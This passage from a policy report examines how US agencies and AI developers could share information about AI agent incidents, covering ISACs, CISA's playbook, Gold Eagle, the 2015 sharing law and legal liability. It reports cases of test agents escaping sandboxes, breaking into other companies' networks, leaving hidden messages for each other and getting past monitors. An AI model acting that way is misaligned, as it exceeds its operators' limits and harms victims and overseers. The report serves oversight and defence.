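A developer that reports within a day will sometimes be wrong. On day 5, it may not know whether its agent acted alone or someone else was using the agent's credentials. Ortega accepts that 24 hours may be too short to understand an incident, but argues that an agency cannot help contain one it hears about late. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes this as a trade-off between missed threats and unnecessary alarms. An overly broad definition of an incident creates needless work, and with an overly complicated one, staff waste time deciding whether it applies.

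Too many reports could be a problem for CISA, which has lost many of its staff. If one developer has thousands of minor incidents, a separate call about each would make the few that matter hard to find. Setting deadlines by severity, as in nuclear incident reporting, would help, though control incidents have no common severity scale yet. A simple start would be to require notice within a day when an agent enters someone else's system, and a monthly report of blocked attempts. Entry into someone else's system is easy to recognize without knowing why the agent did it.

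A false alarm harms the victim less than a late warning. A mistaken warning would waste some of the freight company's time as it checked its logs, but those logs may be gone if the developer waits until it is sure.

The risk of leaks is a better reason for caution. An early report may describe a weakness that the freight company has not fixed, and a stolen or carelessly forwarded copy would show other intruders how to get in. CISA can protect voluntary reports from public disclosure under its program for critical infrastructure information, but this does not prevent theft. The developer can reduce the risk by at first giving the technical details only to the freight company and telling agencies which company is affected and whether the agent is still running. Publication can wait until the freight company has fixed the weakness.

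Legal exposure is harder to avoid. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers criminally and civilly liable for lacking reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Under such a law, reporting one break-in would create a record that the developer knew of the risk before any later one. The October practices do not address legal privilege, which can keep a company's communications with its lawyers out of court. The National Law Review article suggests running investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, which may protect the company but could delay what it tells others.

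Keeping quiet also has legal risks, since the victim or an outside researcher may find the break-in anyway, and the developer would then have to explain the delay. A short first notice with times, systems and passwords adds fairly little to what the victim's own logs could show in court. An explanation of why the agent did it and what staff knew beforehand is more dangerous to the developer. Without some legal protection, developers will probably hand over that explanation last, even though CAISSI needs it most.

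## Setting up an AI information sharing and analysis center

An ISAC collects reports from its members, works out what they have in common and sends back warnings that can reach the next organization an agent might attack. A report to the government does not by itself provide that warning. The Action Plan told the Department of Homeland Security to set up an ISAC for AI. More than 16 months later, there is no sign that the center has opened, although several other channels do parts of its job.

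### How an ISAC works

ISACs originated with Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Clinton signed in May 1998. Private companies owned most of the banks, power lines and telephone networks that the government wanted to protect, so Clinton had officials encourage the owners to create a center. It would gather reports of intrusions and weaknesses, remove sensitive details, and pass the results to industry and government. Clinton left the design to the private sector and suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a model. The directive described a single center, but industries later set up separate ones.

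The financial sector's center, FS-ISAC, opened in 1999 and was one of the first. It is a nonprofit, and its members (banks, insurers and other financial companies) pay for it through dues.

Suppose an employee at a small bank opens an invoice attached to an email, and it installs a program that contacts a server abroad. The bank's security staff send FS-ISAC the server's address, a digital fingerprint of the file, the email's subject line and the time it arrived. They can do this without naming the bank.

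Analysts at the center remove anything else that could identify the bank or its customers, such as the employee's name or the names of internal computers. Then they compare the report with others. If four banks received the same invoice that week, someone is probably targeting the industry. The analysts also check whether innocent websites use the same server, because blocking the server would cut those sites off too.

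The center sends its members an alert that describes the attack and what to look for. The alert carries a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a common set of rules for how widely recipients may share information. Red restricts it to the people who received it directly, while amber lets them share it with colleagues and clients who need to know. Green allows sharing within the wider community, and clear allows sharing with anyone. Other banks load the address and the fingerprint into their security tools, often automatically, and search their old logs for both. A bank that finds a match tells the center, which updates the alert.

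Banks compete, but a thief who fails at one bank will try the next, so each bank benefits from the others' warnings. The weakness of an information sharing center is that a member can read every alert and never contribute.

The Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments, shows what can happen when members don't pay for a center. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs it and gave thousands of public bodies free warnings and monitoring for about 20 years, largely with federal money. In March 2025 CISA cut about $10 million a year from its support for the nonprofit, and on 30 September it let the remaining agreement expire. The ISAC began charging for membership. CISA said it would support these governments directly, through grants and free services. This arrangement may suit a large state, but a small town with one computer technician is the member most likely to leave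 over the fee, and the other members then stop receiving its reports.

### From the Action Plan to December 2026

In 2024, before the Action Plan, a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer suggested that an ISAC for AI might be appropriate. The Georgetown University research center CSET described this as the most ambitious of several options, since an ISAC could fully link AI companies with national security agencies. The less ambitious options were to expand the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA set up in 2021 to work with companies, or to use the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers.

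The White House chose the ambitious option in July 2025. The next substantial public account came on 3 February 2026, when Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity and later its acting director, spoke at an industry conference. He told reporters the plan was "a pre-decisional memo right now", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, meaning that officials had written down options but had not picked one. Andersen knew of no timeline.

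He gave two reasons for caution. The government did not want to build something too similar to what private companies already had. It also wanted to get the center right the first time, so that the industry would not later feel the need for "a separate, parallel group", as Cybersecurity Dive quoted him.

There is little later evidence about the center. In July 2026, CyberScoop's most recent article on the subject was still its report of Andersen's remarks. By then, CISA had finished a related project he discussed that day, an advisory framework for infrastructure operators called ANCHOR-CI (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). In August, *The Invisible Backbone* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), which proposed making AI a critical infrastructure sector, still listed information sharing among the things the AI sector lacked.

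A case in December shows how the government handles such information in the meantime. American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weaken some current cryptography. The national cyber director's office, the NSA and CISA assessed the findings with the companies and concluded that there was no immediate, widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Their joint statement of 2 December gave no role to an AI-ISAC. Direct contact seems to have worked here, but it depends on a company knowing which agencies to approach and leaves those agencies to decide who else should hear about a problem.

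This doesn't prove that the memo has stalled, because officials may have made a decision without announcing it. But an ISAC would have to tell potential members that it exists in order to recruit them.

### A private body with the same name

A private organization launched under the name AI-ISAC in October 2025, three months after the Action Plan. According to its press release, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), it is based at the International Association of Certified ISAOs in Florida. Information sharing and analysis organizations (ISAOs) are a looser category than ISACs and need not serve a particular industry.

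According to the press release, the private center will offer threat intelligence to public and private organizations, along with round-the-clock tools. The release lists two former Homeland Security officials as speakers at the launch event, but no federal agency as a founder or sponsor. The private center had been open for more than three months when Andersen described the government's center as undecided, so the two are separate. The private center's membership is unconfirmed, including its size and whether any major AI developer belongs to it.

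An organization is free to join and may find the service useful. But a hospital with an urgent problem could send its report there and mistakenly believe it has told the government. Until the federal center opens, reports meant for the government should go to CISA or law enforcement.

### Who should run it

Andersen told Nextgov that the most important part was finding the right balance between government and industry leadership. The 1998 directive let industry decide that balance, which led to FS-ISAC. Gold Eagle, the White House clearinghouse for software flaws, is closer to the opposite model, in which federal agencies lead and companies participate.

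The main argument for government control is access to secret intelligence. Intelligence agencies may know that a foreign service is trying to steal a particular company's model when the company does not. Hersman, who wants a center to combine this kind of intelligence with what companies know, notes that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has proposed a federal "fusion point" for information on AI risks and that CSET has argued for sharing national security intelligence with developers. A federal center could also admit small utilities and rural hospitals for free.

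Developers have reasons to withhold information from such a center, because what they share could reach a prosecutor or a regulator. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published an issue brief two days before NIST's workshop in May 2026. It warned that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. The Forum represents the companies that would face those penalties, so it has an interest in keeping sharing voluntary. Its warning is still plausible, because companies can decide to share nothing when sharing is voluntary.

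The Frontier Model Forum is a working example of a member-run system. Its *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that members signed in March 2025 to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats against them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Lawyers designed the exchange to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving monitoring. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies. It has not said publicly what they were, so outsiders cannot judge how much the exchange achieved.

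Member control creates a problem that the banks' center mostly avoids. A bank that reports a fraud is normally the victim, but a developer that reports its agent broke into another company is responsible for the agent, and the victim may not belong to the center. A center run by developers could delay a warning until the lawyers have finished their work. A mixed board would reduce this problem. Developers could control the technical exchange among themselves, while infrastructure operators and CISA would have seats on the committee that decides when to warn others.

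The need for funding is a weaker argument for federal control than it looks, because the largest AI developers can afford dues at least as easily as banks can. Federal money matters for the organizations that would mainly receive warnings, and the states' center shows that they need funding that one budget decision cannot remove.

### A new body or the existing ISACs

The information technology industry's own center, IT-ISAC, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the government doesn't need a new one for AI. It reasons that AI is one of many tools an attacker can use, and nobody has created an ISAC for other tools such as phishing or custom malware. An ISAC is useful because it looks at all the threats its members face and tells them which to deal with first, which a center for a single tool could not do.

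The article also argues that federal agencies can already pass any intelligence they have about AI threats to the existing ISACs, through channels that handle sensitive material. IT-ISAC has groups that discuss AI threats, and the ISACs exchange information through a national council. Each ISAC knows its own industry, so the water sector's center can explain how a new attack could affect a pumping station.

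IT-ISAC would lose influence and perhaps members to a new AI center, but its argument against creating one is strong for attacks that use AI as a tool. A bank blocks a forged email the same way whether a person or an AI model wrote it, so FS-ISAC, the financial sector's existing center, can handle such attacks.

The argument is weaker where AI is the target or the source of the problem, because many industries rely on the same few models. Suppose someone finds a sentence that makes a popular model reveal the documents it has been given. A bank, a hospital and a power company might all use that model, and each could report an odd leak to a different ISAC, where analysts would see only one small incident. The national council might connect the three, but only if someone recognized that they all involved the same model. The model's developer could make the connection sooner and is the only party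 that can fix the model.

A control incident may have no attacker. The existing centers have spent more than 20 years learning how criminals and foreign governments behave, but that knowledge is less useful when an AI agent caused the incident while trying to finish its assigned task.

A possible compromise is to put an AI group inside an existing ISAC and open it to members from other industries. This would save the time needed to set up a board, contracts and secure systems, and would address Andersen's concern about duplication. The host would have to change its rules, though, because a hospital that wants warnings about AI agents has no other reason to join the technology industry's center.

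ARI counts better information sharing among the benefits of designating AI a critical infrastructure sector, but an ISAC doesn't require that designation. Space companies have had an ISAC since 2019, and a former Homeland Security official told Johnson that space is among the industries still asking to be designated.

### Who may join

Developers can share information more frankly in a small group. If 5,000 organizations could read each report, a developer would leave out the details that made it valuable. The Forum piloted its exchange among six member companies and kept the subject narrow so that the engineers working on a problem would receive only information they could use.

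But the White House asked for a center that shares information across critical infrastructure, which six developers do not cover. Even ARI's broad definition of the AI sector leaves out a hospital that uses an agent for scheduling. It might also leave out victims of agent attacks, since an agent can break into a company that has never bought an AI product.

The usual solution is to have more than one sharing group. Developers and government specialists could discuss transcripts and unreleased models in a closed group, under the red label. The center would then write a shorter warning, with a green label, for infrastructure operators and the other ISACs. A hospital needs to know which product is affected, what to switch off and whom to call, but not how the developer trained the model.

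Independent researchers and foreign developers are harder to place in a center's membership. The researchers found several of the 2026 incidents before the developers disclosed them, but they publish for a living and may not want to sign a confidentiality agreement. As for foreign developers, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, to investigate the July attack. An American center would be unlikely to admit that company, though the center's members might need to know about a fault in the model.

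### Attacks only, or control incidents as well

The Action Plan tasks the center with sharing "AI-security threat information and intelligence." An official could read this as covering only data poisoning, model theft and other attacks. But an agent that breaks into a company on its own is also a security threat, so the wording could also cover control incidents. It is less clear whether the wording covers a blocked attempt that endangered nobody.

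A center with a narrow scope would be simpler to set up. ISACs know how to handle attacks, members know what to send, and the existing legal protection for sharing was written for cyber threats. Few companies object to reporting attacks against them.

The argument for including near-misses is that they give warning early enough to act on. OpenAI's agents were leaving each other messages on a shared server in May, seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The Forum's issue brief argues that events too minor for formal reporting may still matter for safety, and that voluntary sharing usually suits them better than a legal duty, which supports using an ISAC for them. Members can also share tentative warnings, whereas a company's lawyers will want a formal report to be accurate.

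The October practices already direct such reports to CAISSI and the NSA, but the text that The Vanguard USA reported does not provide for sharing them with other developers. If CAISSI learned that one company's agents had found a way around a common monitoring tool, another company using the same tool might not hear of it.

Sharing near-misses could produce too many reports, as could reporting to the government, and the Forum warns that reports without context or priority become noise. The center could ask members to share a near-miss only if the same thing could plausibly happen at another company. For example, members would share a case where an agent found a flaw in a widely used sandbox, even if a second barrier stopped the agent, but not one where an agent failed to open a forbidden web page.

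The other objection is legal, since describing an event to 20 other companies leaves a record of what the developer knew, just as a report to the government does. The Forum therefore wants sharing to be separate from reporting, and it stresses in its slides for NIST's workshop that it has no part in mandatory reporting. Separation would encourage candor, but a developer that must report a break-in to CISA should not be able to satisfy that duty by telling other members instead.

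### Why agent behavior is hard to share

Even with the legal questions settled, members would find descriptions of agent behavior harder to use than ordinary threat data. Suppose a developer shares two findings after a test goes wrong. The first is the internet address of a server where its agents stored stolen passwords, along with the hash of a program they left behind. A hash, the fingerprint in the bank example, is a string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Identical files always give the same hash, and changing one character gives a different one.

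The other finding is a sentence: "Our agents left messages for each other on a shared software server."

A hospital, a bank and a rival developer can all use the first finding within minutes by blocking the address and searching their computers for the hash. The data means the same thing to each of them, and they don't need to know who reported it, which model was involved or what the agents were trying to do. It can become outdated, though, because an agent can move to a new server or alter the program slightly.

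The second finding means something different at each company, because whether an action is a control incident depends on the limits the operator set, and those vary. At the rival developer, agents may write to the shared server hundreds of times a day as part of their job. The rival would have to ask what the agents were allowed to do, which model they ran on, what the messages looked like and what task they were working on. The task mattered in the Hugging Face case because many agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. Even with these answers, the rival could not be sure that its own model would do the same, since an AI system can behave differently from one run to the next.

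A better report might explain that agents without the files they needed for a task had left requests for other agents on a server meant only for downloads. It would also give the type of model, the agents' tools and permissions, and what led staff to notice the requests. Another company could then search for unexpected uploads by its own agents.

Better still, the developer could share a small test consisting of a simulated server, a task with a missing file, and a program that records whether the agent leaves a message. Other developers could run the test many times on their own models and count how often the agent leaves one. Such a test is the closest equivalent to a hash for behavior, because the recipient can check it without knowing much about the sender. The Forum's agreement already allows members to use shared information for model tests. But building the test takes days of skilled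 work, and it would be little help to a hospital that can't control how its vendor trains the model.

Anonymizing reports is also harder. FS-ISAC has so many members that a report from "a small bank" could have come from any of thousands. Only a few companies in the world build the most advanced models, so a report about 1,200 agents taking a hacking test on an unreleased research model would identify its author to every other member. A developer may also worry that describing how an agent got past a monitor will show competitors how the monitor works or teach someone else to defeat it. The closed group would have to rely more on confidentiality rules than on anonymity.

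### What CISA's playbook already covers

CISA has had a procedure for sharing information about AI incidents since January 2025, six months before the Action Plan. The *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which grew out of two exercises, explains how developers, providers and users of AI can voluntarily send information to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, and what CISA may do with it.

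The CISA guidebook's most practical feature is a checklist, which an organization without its own format could adopt now. According to Smith (2025), in *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community*, the checklist includes a description of the incident or weakness, how it was detected, and which AI systems and users it affects. Senders can use the Traffic Light Protocol to limit who sees the information.

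The playbook leaves out AI safety concerns that involve risks to life, health, property or the environment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration*. CISA excluded them to keep the playbook to cybersecurity, so it covers some control incidents but may not cover others. A hospital can report an agent that breaks into its network, but a report of an agent cancelling an oxygen delivery by telephone may fall outside the playbook, even though a patient could die. The checklist items Smith mentions also omit the instructions and limits the operator gave the agent, which are the two facts that matter most in a control incident.

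The playbook depends on CISA having staff to read the information it receives, but the agency has lost many of its AI specialists. CISA promised regular updates in 2025, but it is unconfirmed whether it has issued any.

### What Gold Eagle does and how it started so quickly

President Trump ordered the creation of a clearinghouse for software flaws in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the order also requires agencies to protect their own systems against attacks that use AI. The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July, one day after OpenAI's agents finished their intrusion at Hugging Face.

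AI models can now find flaws in software faster than people can repair them. Without coordination, several companies might scan the same program, find the same flaw and send the program's maintainers separate reports. Open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, is especially exposed because volunteers with little time or money often maintain it. Besides checking reports, Gold Eagle is supposed to divide up the scanning and decide which flaws to fix first. An official told Gold that engineers from industry and government then work on the repairs.

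The order puts six officials in charge, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*: the secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the national cyber director, and the heads of the NSA and CISA. The White House has not named the participating companies. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, said developers of open-source AI models were among them.

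Gold Eagle avoided most of the choices that have held up the AI-ISAC. It works with the government's existing authorities and resources, as the White House (2026) noted at the launch, and it sends confirmed flaws through a disclosure platform that CISA already used. It also handles software flaws, which are a familiar kind of information. A flaw has a product name, a version number and usually a fix, so a report means the same thing to everyone who runs that product.

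The same design also creates limits. According to Mondaq, companies are to keep reporting active incidents through existing channels, and flaws that people find by traditional methods still go straight to the disclosure platform. In August, Andersen called for "ruthless prioritization" because AI models were finding so many flaws. An AI-ISAC that accepted reports of near-misses would also need to prioritize strictly.

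In one attack, OpenAI's agents used a flaw in a shared download server to reach the internet. Gold Eagle, as a clearinghouse, could get that flaw repaired, and the flaw is a suitable case for it because an AI model found it and other companies may run the same server. But Gold Eagle has no evident role in telling other developers that the agents had looked for a way to reach the internet. That warning matters because an agent trying to get a missing file may look for another flaw once this one is fixed.

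### What an AI-ISAC would add

The table compares the existing channels. An AI-ISAC would duplicate them, which Andersen and IT-ISAC both want to avoid, unless it did something that none of them does.

| Channel | Who takes part | What it handles | Main gap for agent incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's playbook | Developers, providers and users of AI | Cyber incidents and weaknesses involving AI | Harm outside cybersecurity |
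| Gold Eagle | AI developers, open-source developers, infrastructure companies | Software flaws that AI finds | Active incidents and agent behavior |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six developers | Model weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Victims and most users of agents |
| Existing ISACs | Mostly companies in one industry | Threats to that industry | Regular contact with the developers of agents |
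| October practices | Operators, CAISSI and the NSA | Control incidents and near-misses | No known route to other operators |

The largest gap is between the people who run agents and the people whom agents may harm. In the freight company example, CISA receives one report and CAISSI receives the other. An AI-ISAC with members from both groups could match the two reports by time and address, then warn other freight companies.

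A center might also have helped on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it. If all the major developers had been members, the center could have asked each of them that day to check its agents' traffic from the previous weekend. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so the center could have saved at most four days. The intrusion at Hugging Face was already over, but a new round of OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own network on 19 July, and an earlier answer might have led OpenAI to stop its tests before then.

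The center would have been less useful before the attack. OpenAI knew on 5 July that agents had taken control of its download server, but its staff resumed testing two days later. If OpenAI had warned other developers, one of them might have asked whether the tests should continue, but the warning would have contained far less evidence than OpenAI's staff already had. A company that does not think an event is serious is also unlikely to share information about it voluntarily.

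An AI-ISAC could have helped in a small way in the Medicare case by keeping a list of security contacts, with telephone numbers answered at night. OpenAI would then have had a better place to report the breach than an inbox for public tips, though an American center would need partners abroad to reach an Australian agency. The center could not have shortened the four weeks that OpenAI waited before writing, because an ISAC cannot compel its members to report.

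Some of this work could start before anyone approves the memo. CISA could add the agent's instructions, limits and permissions to its checklist, and an existing ISAC could keep the contact list. The closed group for developers would take longer because its members would first want to know what protection they have if information they share ends up in court.

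## Legal protection for companies that share

The main federal protection for companies that share information about cyberattacks is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 sharing law). It suits victims best, giving strong protection to a bank that warns other banks about a forged invoice but much less to a developer that reports a break-in by its own AI agent. In early December 2026, the law was days from expiring.

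### What the law protects

The 2015 sharing law lets a company monitor its own computer systems for cybersecurity purposes, and other organizations' systems if those organizations consent in writing. CNA reported that without the law, some defensive monitoring might violate wiretapping or surveillance rules. A company may also run "defensive measures", such as a filter that blocks a known attack. It may share these measures and "cyber threat indicators" with other organizations and the federal government. Indicators are facts that describe or identify a threat, such as the address of the server behind the forged invoice. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* grants these permissions "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so they override conflicting statutes.

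Before the bank shares the server's address with FS-ISAC, it must remove any personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. If it does, a court must dismiss any lawsuit against the bank for sharing the address or against FS-ISAC for receiving it. Antitrust law does not stop competing banks from exchanging indicators or helping each other respond.

If the bank also sends the address to the government, the U.S. Code requires agencies to withhold it from anyone who files a public records request. The bank keeps any legal privilege or trade secret protection it had. Agencies may not use the address to regulate the bank's lawful activities, but they may draw on it when writing cybersecurity regulations. Sharing is voluntary, and this law creates no new duty for organizations to act on warnings they receive.

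To be protected from lawsuits, a company that sends indicators to the government electronically generally has to use a process run by the Department of Homeland Security. An AI developer's email to CAISSI or the NSA, the recipients named in the October practices, might not qualify. As an exception, a company that has already shared an indicator through the department may discuss the threat with other agencies, so a developer could send the technical facts to Homeland Security first and then explain them to CAISSI. The president may also name a second agency to receive indicators, but not the NSA or any other part of the Defense Department.

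### Two lapses and a December deadline

Congress gave the 2015 law a ten-year term. Since that term ended, Congress has renewed the law only for months at a time.

| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| Until 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force |
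| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a temporary funding law |

The February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). It therefore covered the earlier gaps, but a company that shared information during a lapse could not have known that Congress would make the renewal retroactive.

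President Trump signed the temporary funding law on 2 September. Congress had not agreed on another by 1 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. CBS News's *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* said a further stopgap appeared inevitable, and the White House had suggested one lasting until 31 March. It is unconfirmed whether the next stopgap will renew the sharing law.

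A longer renewal depends on the annual defense bill. Section 1706 of the House version would extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The Senate version has no extension, Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, opposes a long renewal unless Congress also restricts government pressure on social media companies. The defense bill might fail for the first time in decades because of disputes over its cost and the Iran war, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). The law's prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate and Paul loses the chair.

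The lapses seem to have done limited damage so far. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. This matters for an AI-ISAC because its members would have to start sharing while the law's future was in doubt.

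### Reading the definitions for a control incident

Under a U.S. Code (2024) definition, a cybersecurity threat is an action involving a computer system that "may result in an unauthorized effort to adversely impact" the secrecy, accuracy, availability or general security of a system or its data. An indicator must be information needed to describe or identify one of several listed things, including ways of defeating a security control, security vulnerabilities, the actual or potential harm from an incident, and "any other attribute" of a threat that the company may lawfully disclose.

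Daniel told Roll Call that he could make "a good argument" that these definitions cover much of what AI requires. He still wanted Congress to add newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. He was speaking about AI in general, and no court or agency is known to have ruled on how the definitions apply to a control incident, so the reading below is analysis rather than settled law.

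The test agent's use of a stolen password to log in to the freight company's network and copy shipping records probably counts as a threat. The definition does not mention a human attacker, and the agent exposed confidential records without permission. A lawyer could object that an "effort to adversely impact" a system implies an aim to do harm, while the agent may have been acting only to finish its task. That objection is stronger when an agent damages its operator's own system using access the operator gave it. An agent that cancels a delivery by telephone probably falls outside the law, because it endangers no information system.

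If the break-in is a threat, the network traces plausibly qualify as indicators. They include the address the agent connected from, the stolen password and the hash of any program it left behind. A human intruder would leave the same kind of evidence. The developer could keep the name of the employee whose account the agent used, because it is directly related to the threat, but would have to remove customers' names from the copied records.

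Parts of the transcripts of the agent's actions plausibly qualify. The commands it used to escape its test show how it defeated a security control, which is on the list. A transcript may also contain thousands of lines about the agent's task and plans, and a court might decide that those lines aren't necessary to identify the threat. The developer could share only the relevant extracts, but readers would then lose some of the context that explains the agent's behavior.

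Legal protection is most doubtful for details about the model. The model's name might be an attribute of the threat, as the name of a malicious program would be, and a list of the agent's tools and permissions could help explain how it got out. The argument is weaker for the model's training, the results of earlier tests or the reasons staff let a test continue, because those facts describe the developer more than the threat. CAISSI would still want them.

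Near-misses plausibly qualify if they involve a computer system. An action is a threat if it "may result" in an unauthorized effort, and the list includes potential harm. An agent's blocked attempt to leave its sandbox could therefore count, even though CIRCIA would not require a report of it. A flaw in the sandbox would qualify as a vulnerability even if no agent had used it. It is doubtful that odd behavior would qualify if it broke no security control, such as agents leaving each other requests on a download server. The developer might still be able to share a rule that detects such requests, because the rule could be a defensive measure.

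Law firm guidance on Mondaq about programs for sharing AI-discovered flaws recommends that companies check whether participation qualifies for protection under the 2015 law. If this is unclear, they can look for protection in the program's contract terms. An AI-ISAC could also use contract terms to protect companies that share transcripts and model details, but a contract binds only its parties, so it would not prevent legal action by a prosecutor or by a victim who had never joined the center.

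### The forum that closed in March 2025

Companies and agencies also need to discuss threats together in private. For nearly two decades, they did so through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. Federal law generally requires groups that advise the government to hold open meetings and make their records available. The council operated outside those requirements, according to HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, so a power company could describe a weakness to officials and competitors without disclosing it to the public. CyberScoop reported that the FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies used the council to coordinate with infrastructure operators on attacks and vulnerabilities.

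The Department of Homeland Security canceled the council in March 2025, four months after CISA published its *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024). The 2015 law still protected indicators that companies shared, and officials could still call individual companies. But a group that met to agree on advice for the department might have to hold its meetings in public.

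The replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), dates from 1 July 2026, ten days before the attack on Hugging Face. Like the old council, it is based on a provision of the Homeland Security Act that lets the secretary exempt advisory groups from the open-meeting rules. ANCHOR-CI therefore probably restores the private discussions, though how the exemption applies to each of its councils is unconfirmed. It can operate for two years, or longer if the secretary extends it.

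ANCHOR-CI may suit AI companies better than its predecessor did. According to Edwards, it provides for councils for each sector, for regions, for problems that cross sectors, and for industries that do not fit the traditional sectors. AI developers could join a council of the last kind without waiting for the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure. It is unconfirmed whether an AI council exists.

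A private meeting keeps the public out, but a prosecutor or plaintiff may still be able to demand records of what a developer said there. ANCHOR-CI also cannot replace an AI-ISAC, because its formal job is to advise the department.

### Why a developer might keep quiet

A developer that reports a break-in by its own AI agent takes a legal risk that a bank reporting a forged invoice largely avoids. The developer's report may give evidence against it to regulators, prosecutors and the people the agent harmed, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does not fully protect it from any of the three.

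Agencies may not use indicators to regulate a company's "lawful activities", but a regulator could argue that a break-in is not lawful. The law more clearly lets agencies use indicators to investigate and prosecute several kinds of crime, including offenses under the main federal anti-hacking statute. The Justice Department's task force has not yet issued its guidance on such prosecutions.

The protection from lawsuits covers sharing information about an incident, but not the incident itself. The freight company could not sue the developer for sending a warning about the stolen password, but it could sue over the break-in, and it would learn from the warning whom to sue.

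A developer that considered only its own legal risk might therefore say nothing. CNA reported that AI companies often disclosed agents' escapes weeks or months late, which fits this incentive but does not prove that lawyers caused the delays. OpenAI gave a different reason for its late notice in the Medicare case.

### Immunity and narrower protections

Congress could remove the risk by making a developer immune from lawsuits and penalties over any incident it reports. The main objection is that this could shield negligence. Under full immunity, a prompt report by OpenAI in July might have prevented any court from deciding whether the company was careless to keep testing after the warning signs in May. Hugging Face would have had to pay for its own repairs. Other developers would also have less reason to stop a risky test.

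Supporters of immunity can reply that nobody can warn the next victim about an incident that stays secret. This is a good reason to protect a company's report of an incident, but it does not require protecting the conduct that led to the incident.

CIRCIA, the 2022 law behind the 72-hour rule, bars courts and regulators from using a company's CIRCIA report to CISA, or any document the company created solely to prepare it, as evidence. This protection does not cover the underlying logs, transcripts and staff emails. CIRCIA also bars lawsuits based solely on the filing of a required report. In the freight case, a jury would not see the developer's report to CISA but could see the agent's transcript.

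| Protection | What it shields | What the victim could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 sharing law | Sharing of indicators and defensive measures | Sue over the break-in |
| Contract terms of a sharing center | Confidentiality among members | Sue, unless the victim agreed otherwise |
| CIRCIA's evidence rule | The report and documents made only for it | Sue, using the original logs and transcripts |
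| Full immunity | The developer's conduct | Nothing against the developer |

CIRCIA's evidence rule is the best fit for control incidents, because it would let a developer write a frank explanation without creating new evidence that could be used at trial. Its wording appears to cover both voluntary and required reports to CISA. The October practices suggest sending such explanations directly to CAISSI or the NSA, but a developer that did so could not count on the rule, because it covers only reports to CISA.

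Congress could extend the rule to those two bodies and to near-misses, on the condition that the developer promptly warns anyone whose systems its agent entered. Some developers would still hesitate, because a victim who knows about a break-in can ask a court for the logs. But the condition would prevent developers from gaining protection by telling the government without telling the victim.

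## Detecting and containing an AI agent that acts against its operators

A developer's responders have to find the agent and stop it while its lawyers decide what the company can safely tell others. The usual methods assume that an intruder comes from outside, behaves differently from authorized users, works from machines that responders can isolate, and cannot alter the responders' own tools. An agent that acts against its operator may not fit any of these assumptions. But the operator can do things that the victim of a break-in cannot, such as switching the agent off.

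### An intruder who is already inside

The hospital in the payroll example detected the thief through an unexpected foreign login. Much of ordinary security similarly checks what enters a network. But an AI agent starts inside the network, on its operator's machines, with passwords and access keys the operator gave it.

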